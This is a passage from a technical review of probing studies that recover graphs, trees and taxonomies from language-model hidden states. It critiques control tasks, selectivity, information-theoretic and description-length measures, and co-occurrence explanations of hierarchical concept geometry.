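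None of these baselines can detect whether a statement already appears in the prompt. In a ProofWriter problem, the given facts appear there word for word and the conclusions don't, so a model that only tracks whether a statement has appeared before would already separate many shallow nodes from deeper ones. A fairer comparison would add a baseline feature for whether the statement occurs in the problem.

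The best layer depended on the part of the graph. Shallow nodes were easiest to place using earlier layers and deep nodes using later ones, and edges that skip several levels became recoverable in later layers than edges between adjacent levels. Zhong and colleagues rescaled the edge scores within each group, so the comparison shows where each kind of edge emerges but not how well the probe finds it.

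The decoded graphs contained too many edges, and recall was higher than precision in every layer. In one example, the graph decoded from layer 8 had four of the six true edges and many false ones, while the graph from layer 22 had five true edges and few false ones. The pattern across layers was similar on GSM8K and in models from other families, including Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-3.2-3B.

### While the model writes its answer

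Zhong and colleagues also tracked the graph as models reasoned in writing. They stopped each answer after a set number of tokens, from 0 to 8,192. They then took node vectors either by appending each statement to the unfinished answer or by using the places where the model had mentioned the statement.

On ProofWriter, edge F1 scores started out similar for Qwen3-14B's correct and incorrect answers, then kept rising for the correct ones and stayed fairly flat for the incorrect ones. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, the score rose well before the final answer appeared. Recovered structure also grew more during generation in larger Qwen3 models, and hardly grew at all in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

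The difference may come from the written text rather than from hidden reasoning. A model that is solving a problem correctly writes down the right intermediate conclusions, usually in a sensible order, and these become part of the text it reads. The probe may then recover a graph that the model has just described in its own output. A rise before the final answer doesn't rule this out, since the written steps also come before the answer. Testing this would require comparing the probe with a parser that extracts the graph from the same unfinished text.

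### Paths through small trees

Dawes and colleagues gave models a drawing of a binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes, or through three nodes in a given order. The trees had only three or seven nodes. The researchers took the node vectors from the numbers in the model's final answer, so they could probe only the nodes on the path it gave.

They reduced each hidden state to its ten main directions of variation before training the probes, which makes it harder for the probes to memorise the training data. In the best layer, the distance probe's typical error was about 0.6 edges for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which solved 89% of the problems exactly, and about 1.1 edges for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 23%. Probes trained on separate parts of the data found similar directions. The predicted distances were more accurate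 when the model's answer was right.

However, the node's place in the answer could explain much of these results. In a shortest path, two nodes three places apart in the list are also three edges apart in the tree. A probe that detects only position would therefore get every distance right in a correct answer with a single start and end. It would do worse on wrong answers, where position no longer matches the tree, and it would still work on deeper trees. Randomly numbering the nodes does not remove this clue. Paths through three nodes would make a better test because they can double back, in which case position no longer matches distance in the tree.

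Position would also help explain why distance carried over to deeper trees and depth did not. The first node of a path may be the root or a leaf, so its place in the answer doesn't determine its depth. Depth was hard to recover even on the small trees, where its best-layer correlation for the 14-billion-parameter model was 0.37. The drop to between 0.2 and 0.3 on deeper trees is therefore smaller than it appears.

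Dawes and colleagues collected 400 written solutions to GSM8K math problems from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on, and each step's node vector was the average hidden state over its tokens. On correct solutions, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model. All four were above the shuffled-node baselines, but they may be too high because the researchers selected the best layer without separate data.

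Here depth was easier to recover than distance, the reverse of the tree task. Position may again explain this, because later steps usually depend on longer chains of earlier ones. The chat model wrote shorter solutions in which most steps followed directly from the previous one, and its depth correlation was slightly higher. On two types of tree question from HiBench, a benchmark for hierarchical reasoning, the gap was larger, with 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance.

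### How comparable the three studies are

| | Diego-Simón and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Dawes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | a name | a fact or conclusion | a numbered tree node |
| Source of the node vector | a list after the description | the statement, placed after the problem | the model's own answer |
| Edges stated in the prompt | all | none directly | all, in a drawing |
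| Test beyond the training data | new graphs, names and wordings | new problems | new trees, including deeper ones |

The node vectors differ in how much they help a probe recover the graph. A name such as "Joseph" reveals little about its place in an invented family beyond gender, so the rest has to come from the description. A full statement has its own meaning, which may suggest whether it is a premise or a conclusion. A number in a path appears after the model has solved the problem, or tried to.

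The evidence for transfer also differs. Diego-Simón and colleagues applied a trained probe to names it had never seen, which rules out memorised facts about particular names. Dawes and colleagues applied theirs to deeper trees, but the order of the answer could also explain their result. They trained new probes for mathematics, as did Zhong and colleagues. Those results show that the method works on several tasks, but not that a model uses the same dimensions for all of them. The Polar Probe results suggest that it often doesn't, since the relation directions for the five domains hardly overlapped, except those for spatial layouts and ordered variables.

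### Described graphs and knowledge from training

Recovering an invented family tree doesn't show that the model has a family tree of the British royals stored in its weights. A direct test would be to train a Polar Probe on invented families, then apply it to real people named in a prompt that doesn't mention their relations. None of the three studies did this. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the directions for described relations hardly overlap with the word vectors that enter the first layer, but a model could still retrieve learned relations in later layers.

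Even when the prompt describes the graph, a model still relies on knowledge from training. To combine "James is the dad of Joseph" with "Emily is the sister of James", it must use the meanings of the relation words, which it can only have learned in training. ProofWriter and GSM8K are public collections from 2021, so the models may also have been trained on some of the problems and solutions. The freshly generated families and layouts are therefore stronger evidence that a model can build a graph that wasn't in its training data.

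## Whether the probe found the graph or learned it

Most of the probes described so far were trained on labels from the graph they were supposed to find. With enough labels, a flexible enough probe might learn the relations from the labels, even if the vectors only identify the words. Suppose every concept had its own random vector. A large probe could still learn that the vector for "poodle" belongs under the one for "dog", and could reproduce much of WordNet from vectors that contain no taxonomy.

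### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a control task that it can solve only by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a verb and "the" always an adjective. The hidden states can help with this task only by identifying the word. Memorising the tags also works on new sentences, except for words that did not occur in training.

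Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both tag 95% of words correctly, but the first scores 90% on the control task and the second 60%. Their selectivities are 5 and 35 points. The first probe could have got most of its real score by memorising each word's usual tag, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states.

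Hewitt and Liang tested common probes on ELMo's first context-dependent layer. They also had the probes find each word's parent in the grammar tree. In the control version, they randomly chose whether each word would attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and kept that choice wherever the word appeared.

| Probe | Task | Real (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
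| Linear | tags | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | tags | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | parents | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | parents | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | parents | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

When the probe predicted tags, adding a hidden layer raised real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its units during training, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on tags to 16.6, with almost no loss of real accuracy.

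Selectivity can also show a difference between two sets of hidden states that accuracy barely registers. A linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that ran on ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network makes it easier to identify the word, which is often enough to guess its tag.

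### Random labels in recent studies

Barez and colleagues still presented selectivity as a baseline for probes in 2026, but it doesn't suit every property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured it throughout the training of two language models. For a word's depth in the grammar tree, selectivity kept rising but was negative at every stage. The random labels are easier to extract than depth because they depend only on the word, while depth depends on the sentence. A negative value therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack the tree.

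Splitting by concept also prevents a control task with random parents from measuring how flexible the probe is. No probe can guess the random parent of a concept it has never seen, so every probe scores at chance on the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* had this problem with its word-sequence tasks, where the test sequences never occurred in training. The control scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

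The split already rules out memorised facts about individual concepts, so a control task adds little. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) illustrates how many failures testing on new examples can reveal. On Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, 591 probes put the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of training examples. Of these, 426 did so for fewer than 10% of test examples.

Many studies shuffle labels among examples instead of fixing one label per word. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) did it with small networks trained on formal tasks such as matching brackets. In both, the control probes scored about as well as guessing. This is weaker evidence than a low score on a control task, because even a probe with unlimited capacity would fail once shuffling has destroyed any rule that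 could carry over to new examples. The same applies to the shuffled labels in Zhong and colleagues' study of reasoning graphs. Shuffling can reveal a leak between training and test data, or labels that are easy to guess from their frequency, but it can't show whether the probe learned the task.

A described graph has no fixed link between name and label for a probe to memorise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes a similar argument against using control tasks for its probes of character counting. A probe is more likely to use position as a clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested for this by shuffling the true labels only among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so the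 real probes had detected more than position.

This control would also suit Dawes and colleagues' paths through small trees, where a probe could infer the distance between two nodes from their positions in the answer. In a correct shortest path, all pairs of nodes separated by the same number of steps have the same distance, so shuffling distances among those pairs would change nothing. Selectivity would therefore be zero, revealing the shortcut.

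### The information-theoretic argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between finding structure and learning the task. Let $T$ be a label such as a part of speech, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the hidden states that a network computes from it. The mutual information $I(T;R)$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$, measured in bits. Processing can lose information but can't add any:

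$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one can recover a sentence from its vectors. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of an untrained network's hidden states, as long as one can recover the sentence from them.

A probe's average loss, when it predicts probabilities, has three parts:

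$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{probe error}$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, and the probe error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A probe with a smaller error gives a closer estimate of the mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. They also object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes memorising facts about words.

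They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. For labels of grammatical relations, BERT's advantage was largest in English, at 12% of the total uncertainty. FastText left 1.00 of the original 4.48 bits unexplained and BERT left 0.45, so BERT cut the remaining uncertainty by more than half.

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its hidden state identifies the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. But the probes had too little data to learn the mapping from hidden state to fastText vector. Even with powerful probes, the scores partly measured how easy the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

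The argument holds for a learned graph even though the word "poodle" doesn't reveal that poodles are dogs, because mutual information assumes an ideal probe that already has the correct label for every input. A probe with a copy of WordNet can determine the relation from the words "dog" and "poodle", or from any two vectors that identify these words, even random ones. By this measure random vectors contain all of WordNet, so mutual information can't show what a model learned in training.

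*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the dispute over controls by concluding that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe. According to the summary in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), later work also measured what a representation adds beyond a baseline for a specified family of probes. The definition of this measure therefore includes the limits on the probe.

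### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. Bob needs the same probe to decode the labels, so the message length has to account for the probe too.

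In the online version, Alice first sends a small block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and Alice sends the first 100 at one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of each remaining label, the other 900 take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the probability is 0.6, the total is about 763 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 labels might reach the same accuracy in both cases, but the probe in the first case needed far fewer examples to predict the labels well from its hidden states.

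Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Code, real (kilobits) | Code, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, although all ten encoded the real tags in fewer bits.

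A second version, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removes unneeded units from the probe. The probe on layer 1 began with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. It kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Probes labelling grammatical relations reached 94.0% accuracy with ELMo's first layer and 90.3% with a randomly initialised version. The description lengths were 74 and 106 kilobits, compared with 175 for the word vectors alone.

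If Alice sent the labels for pairs in a concept graph in random order, later blocks would contain concepts from earlier ones, and the probe could save bits by memorising those concepts. Using only new concepts in each block would prevent this.

### The case for simple probes

A simple probe can distinguish BERT from an untrained network and from the sentence itself, whereas an ideal probe would recover the same tree from all three. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a simple probe may reveal whether hidden states arrange information so that later processing can easily use it. In a transformer, attention heads and MLPs first apply linear maps to the hidden state, so a relation that a linear probe can extract is also easy for the next layer to extract.

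Simple probes also tend to memorise less, but a linear probe can still memorise, as the bilinear probe did when it scored 82.4% on random parents. The distance probe is more restricted, because one symmetric formula has to fit every pair of words in a tree. Consistent with this, it fitted Limisiewicz and Mareček's random trees poorly even in training.

A simple probe can still miss information that is encoded in a more complicated form. Hewitt and Liang's probe with two hidden layers found 93.9% of parents, five points more than the bilinear one. They take this as a sign that a bilinear function can't extract everything ELMo encodes about the tree. But the larger probe's selectivity was only 1.9, so the extra accuracy could also come from the probe learning the task itself.

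Training both a linear probe and one with a hidden layer can help to interpret a low score. In *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe recovered one property with an accuracy of only 0.56 in one layer. A probe with a hidden layer reached 0.53, so the restriction to linear maps probably didn't cause the low accuracy.

### A parser with the same matrix

Two probes of the same size can also disagree because they train on different losses. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix $B$ and its distance formula but trained them as a parser:

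$$\text{loss} = \sum_{(i,j)\in \text{true tree}} d_B(i,j) \;-\; \min_{\text{trees}} \sum_{(i,j)\in \text{tree}} d_B(i,j)$$

This is the total length of the true tree's edges minus that of the minimum spanning tree. It is zero when the true tree is a minimum spanning tree.

In the earlier example of decoding a tree from predicted distances, the minimum spanning tree is correct, so the parser's loss is zero and its training would stop. The structural probe's errors still add up to 1.9, mostly because it places animal and poodle 1.2 apart instead of 2. Its training would keep adjusting $B$ to correct distances that don't affect the tree.

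Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher correlation with true distances in all nine. The parser only has to place words near or far apart, so it can find edges but ranks longer distances poorly. When the researchers instead measured path lengths within each predicted tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

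The hidden states and the size of $B$ were the same, so the 11-point difference can't reflect what BERT encodes. A linear map may therefore recover more edges than a structural probe's UUAS indicates, and a small gap between two models may depend on the loss. Hall Maudslay and colleagues see no basic difference between a probe and a small parser, and they tentatively prefer UUAS because researchers understand it better.

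That preference makes sense if the aim is a list of edges. But Hewitt and Manning claimed that distances in BERT's hidden states match whole trees, and a parser that only separates near from far doesn't test this. The distance loss and the correlation are better suited to that claim. A reviewer also objected that a parser's loss builds in the assumption of a tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, in the form of distances.

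### Recognising general words

A probe for taxonomies can also take the shortcut that Levy and colleagues found, accepting any pair whose second word is a typical category word. They found that some of the strongest features behind this in older word vectors recorded that a word often follows "other", "any" or "kinds of", or comes before "such as". Adding a term that compares the two words made classifiers accept fewer mismatched pairs, but F1 hardly improved.

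*Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) shows that a classifier can score almost perfectly while relying on the shortcut. A linear classifier separated hypernym pairs from random nouns with an average precision of 0.995 for its 100 highest-ranked pairs. The study then added 139 mismatched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The classifier accepted 121 of them, and its average precision fell to 0.575. A similarity measure that needed no training scored slightly higher with the added pairs than without them.

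Testing on held-out words doesn't remove the shortcut. When *Hypernyms under Siege* split the words between the training and test sets, keeping about 70% of the pairs, scores did not fall dramatically. The study suggests that classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain general words. For example, "device" in the training set lies close to "appliance" in the test set, so the classifier treats them alike.

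The shortcut also affects models that predict a degree of relatedness. In *HyperLex* (2016), people rated to what degree one concept is a type of another, giving (plant, animal) 0.13 and (mammal, animal) 10. Two regression models gave both pairs about 7.

Including mismatched pairs in the training data as negative examples helps. *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016) found that its classifier accepted up to 100% of mismatched pairs as hypernyms before it was trained on any. After training with 3,200 of them, it mistook only 576 of 6,400 unrelated pairs for hypernyms, though its overall score fell from 90.7% to 84%.

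Although the triplets that Aspillaga and colleagues used included mismatched pairs, a classifier could still have scored well by comparing how general two concepts are. For animal, poodle and sonata, a classifier that accepts any pair in the right order of generality accepts the true pair and at most two of the five false ones. If the balanced test set contained the five kinds of false pair equally often, its F1 would be at least 0.83, close to the study's best score of 0.84. A classifier that accepts related pairs in either order would score 0.91. One that applies both rules would make no errors on this test, but it could still put "poodle" under "feline".

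### What each control rules out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | The probe can get the score from concept identity alone | Other features of the real vectors, such as how general a word is |
| Shuffled labels | Data leaks and labels that are easy to guess | A rule that the probe learned from the true labels |
| Untrained network | The score comes from spelling, word order or the network's design | Anything else that training added, including copied neighbours |
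| Held-out concepts | The probe memorised facts about individual concepts | Recognising general words and broad categories |
| Mismatched pairs | The probe only recognises general words | Recognising that two concepts are related, without knowing how |

Random vectors test for memorising only if the same concepts occur in both the training and test pairs, and in Aspillaga and colleagues' study they did not.

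An untrained network is a stricter comparison, because its hidden states still reflect the input. If a tokenizer splits "sheepdog" and "bulldog" so that both contain the token "dog", even random weights may give them similar node vectors. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, as did Voita and Titov, so their comparisons show what training added to the use of context. Much of the knowledge in a taxonomy may already be in the word vectors, so a comparison for taxonomies would have to randomise those too.

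*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a probe's score with scores from many untrained networks, and its own tests used 100. In a test of spatial information, the trained model scored only slightly higher than the random networks, but by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The comparison also matters for methods other than probing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders got similar explanation scores on random and trained transformers.

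A study needs false pairs from nearby branches to test whether a probe detects more than relatedness and generality. Aspillaga and colleagues' triplets lacked such pairs. A probe that accepts "canine" as a parent of "poodle" but rejects "feline" must have detected something more specific.

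## What word statistics can explain

Even when a probe passes every control for memorising, the graph may be in the vectors only because related words occur together in text. Articles about poodles mention dogs, so a table of how often words appear near each other already contains part of the taxonomy. If the hidden states contain no more information than that table, a successful probe shows that the model has learned the counts, but not that it represents the relation "is a kind of".

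### From co-occurrence to a tree

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out what shape the counts alone would give a set of word vectors. They measured how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ is how common word $i$ is. $M_{ij}$ is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and it can't exceed 2.

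In English Wikipedia, the average of $M_{ij}$ fell roughly exponentially with the number of edges $d$ between two words in WordNet:

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\,d}$$

This gives 0.57 for words one edge apart, 0.17 for two edges and 0.05 for three.

Word2vec learns fixed word vectors whose inner products approximate $M$. If the match were exact and $M_{ij}$ were always equal to its average $f(d)$, the squared distance between two words would be

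$$\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2 = 2f(0) - 2f(d)$$

or 2.79, 3.60, 3.84 and 3.91 for one to four edges. These values differ greatly from the path lengths but are in the same order. A Spearman correlation would be 1 and a minimum spanning tree would recover every edge, without a probe or a language model. The formula contains no direction, however, because "dog" appears near "poodle" exactly as often as "poodle" appears near "dog".

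Nava and Wyart's main result concerns the axes along which such vectors vary most. In a tree where "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish", these axes correspond to the eigenvectors of $M$. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only stretches. The stretching factor, called the eigenvalue, measures how much the words vary along that axis.

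One such list has 1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the rest. Every other word is equally far from bird and fish, so their contributions to it cancel. For bird itself, the product is $f(0)-f(2) = 1.80$, and for fish it is −1.80. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. A list with opposite signs for the animal and plant branches works in the same way, but three words on each side now reinforce each other, so its eigenvalue is larger. With the fitted $f$, the four largest are:

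| Axis | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words, same sign | 3.47 |
| Animal, bird and fish against plant, flower and tree | 2.71 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |

The other three axes contrast words at different levels of the tree.

Nava and Wyart proved that broad splits come before finer ones in any tree where all leaves have the same depth and all other nodes have the same number of children. The proof also requires $M_{ij}$ to depend only on the distance between the words, and $f$ to be positive and to fall with every step. WordNet meets none of these conditions exactly. Its branches are irregular, and individual word pairs scatter around the average.

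### The check on word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart took 15-word binary trees from WordNet, using nouns that are a single token in Google's Gemma 2B and have a clearly preferred sense. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the top $k$ predicted axes and the top $k$ axes of the actual vectors. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and averages $k/15$ if the axes are chosen at random.

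The vectors from both word2vec and Gemma overlapped with the prediction far more than they did after being shuffled across the whole vocabulary. They also overlapped more than when only the 15 vectors within each tree were shuffled, which rules out the possibility that any set of related words would produce the same overlap. The result held across the 21 root concepts with enough descendants to build such trees.

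The word2vec test is only partly independent, because Nava and Wyart computed those vectors directly from $M$. It mainly shows that the average pattern holds despite variation among individual pairs. The Gemma test is more informative, but it used unembeddings, the fixed vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. In hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was much weaker, though still above both shuffled baselines. Those hidden states came from single words without a sentence, and from one layer chosen without tuning. Even so, the account has much less support for hidden states, which most probing studies use, than for unembeddings.

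The match with Gemma doesn't prove that co-occurrence produced its geometry either. The theorem applies to any vectors whose similarity falls with distance in the tree, so a model that had learned the taxonomy in some other way would have the same axes. Nava and Wyart have good reason to say that hierarchical geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy, but their title makes a stronger causal claim. Testing it would require changing the training text and checking whether the geometry changes accordingly, as Sobotka and colleagues did with their invented taxonomy.

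### The functional reading

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had explained hierarchical geometry by what the vectors do. In their slides for the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) start from the requirement that moving along a concept's direction should change the probability of that concept alone. Turning a bird into a fish, for instance, should not make the output any less about an animal. For a hierarchy, they derive that the vector for a specific concept is the vector for the general one plus a perpendicular step:

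$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

This resembles Coenen and colleagues' tree construction, in which every edge is a perpendicular step. Park and colleagues found the predicted right angles among 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma, and the published version also covers LLaMA-3.

Nava and Wyart then ran the same test on vectors built from $f$ alone. The angles were again close to 90 degrees, but they varied more than in Gemma. No model used these vectors to predict or control anything, so angles near 90 degrees aren't evidence that a model keeps its concepts separately adjustable.

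Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results even from random data in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose robin, owl, trout and salmon have four perpendicular unit vectors, which contain no taxonomy. If the vector for a concept is the average over its members, animal is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and bird is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting animal from bird gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the animal vector because every bird in the example is also included in the animal average.

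Comparing true parents with randomly chosen ones doesn't expose this problem, because a random parent usually shares no members with the child, and the angle is then far from 90 degrees even for random vectors. Nava and Wyart used a better version of the test, which reduces the overlap between the two lists by drawing 70% of the words independently for each concept. With this version, Gemma's angles were closer to 90 degrees than those of vectors shuffled across the vocabulary. Some of the pattern is therefore in the vectors, but co-occurrence can produce that part too.

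The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

### Distance without direction in mathematics

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied mathematical concepts described by whole texts. Definitions settle which of these concepts includes which. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. The study covers 97 structures and 520 ancestor pairs, in which one structure is a special case of the other, directly or through intermediate steps.

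A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Gangloff ran four other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on these texts and took the hidden state at the last token of each. Each concept's vector $v_c$ is the average hidden state over its texts minus the average over all concepts. Computing these vectors involves no training on the graph, so any graph structure in them can't have come from labels. But averaging can't pick out the relevant dimensions the way a trained distance probe can.

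The study then asked how strongly texts about one structure $c$ score on the vector of another, $c'$:

$$r(c\to c') = \frac{v_c\cdot v_{c'}}{s_{c'}}$$

where $s_{c'}$ is the average score of the texts about $c'$ on their own vector, calculated without letting a text contribute to the vector that scores it. The ratio is 1 if texts about $c$ score as high on $c'$ as its own texts do, and 0 if they score like an average text.

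The ratio fell steadily with distance in the graph. It averaged between 0.72 and 0.85 from a structure to its parent and between 0.52 and 0.59 to an ancestor two steps away. In layer 16 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages at longer distances were:

| Steps apart | Ancestor pairs | Unrelated structures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Gangloff tested for inclusion in two ways. Containment is the probability that an ancestor pair has a higher ratio than an unrelated pair at the same distance. Directionality is the share of ancestor pairs in which texts about the special case score higher on the general structure than the other way round. In both cases, 0.50 is chance. The results for layer 16 were:

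| | Containment | Directionality |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Word statistics | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Across the three layers tested, containment ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 and directionality from 0.54 to 0.59, and every 95% interval included chance. The intervals extend roughly 0.1 to either side, so the study can't exclude a weak effect. The higher averages for ancestor pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model would be consistent with one. But these results don't provide a reliable way to determine the direction of the graph's edges.

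The directionality test is also narrower than its name suggests, because it checks only whether general structures have shorter vectors than their special cases. The product $v_c\cdot v_{c'}$ is the same in both orders, so whenever it is positive, the comparison depends only on $s_c$ and $s_{c'}$, which are close to the squared lengths of the two vectors. A Polar Probe or a depth probe could look for direction elsewhere in the same vectors, but Gangloff did not train either. Gangloff did check whether adding the same requirement, such as having inverses, to different structures moves their vectors in the same direction. The average cosine between these moves was only 0.03 to 0.06.

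### Subtracting the words

Gangloff repeated every measurement with vectors computed from the words of the texts instead of a model's hidden states. Each text became a list of weights for its words and two-word phrases, with high weights for terms that are frequent in that text and rare in the others. Latent semantic analysis, a standard method, then compressed each list to 512 numbers, so that texts on the same subject end up close together even if they share few words.

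These word vectors showed the same decline with distance. When Gangloff predicted each model's ratios from the word-based ones, the unexplained remainder no longer fell with distance, except in one layer where the word-based ratios explained almost nothing. The findings on inclusion stayed the same when Gangloff removed texts that named an ancestor, and when Wikipedia articles replaced the generated texts.

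Word statistics were also better at recognising which texts belonged to a concept, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the models' hidden states. Using only the last token put the models at a disadvantage, since averaging over all tokens raised their AUC to between 0.95 and 0.97.

A model that does more than count words could still leave a remainder of zero. If a model had worked out the inclusion graph from definitions, its ratios would fall with distance. The word-based ratios would fall too, because texts about closely related structures use similar terms. Subtracting what the two share would then remove the model's own representation of distance along with the influence of the words. Gangloff accepts that a model may represent the structure more richly than this comparison can detect. But the result does establish that the distances in these concept vectors are not evidence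 of anything beyond vocabulary.

### Where word counts fail

Gangloff then trained a linear probe on statements such as "$S_3$ is an abelian group", where $S_3$ is the group of all reorderings of three objects. The probe used the hidden state at the last token to predict whether each statement was true. The example is false, but it is a near miss because $S_3$ is a group and fails only the extra requirement that the order in which elements are combined must not matter. The evaluation compared true statements with near misses like this one, all about structures that did not appear in the probe's training statements.

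The AUC was about 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.98 for the 32-billion one. The larger model also got all 72 direct comparisons right in pairs such as $S_3$ and the integers, where only the integers form an abelian group. A probe given information about the object but not the structure scored below chance, so the successful probe must combine both.

The same kind of probe, applied to word counts, reached 0.58 when the test object was new and only 0.20 when the structure was new. But this baseline could hardly have done well, because it adds up one weight for each word and the data contained both "is" and "is not" statements. If the integers have a higher weight than $S_3$, the probe correctly ranks "the integers are an abelian group" above the same statement about $S_3$, but it also wrongly ranks "the integers are not an abelian group" above "$S_3$ is not an abelian group".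 No choice of weights gets both right. A stronger baseline would count how often $S_3$ appears near "non-abelian" in a large body of text and would handle the "not" separately.

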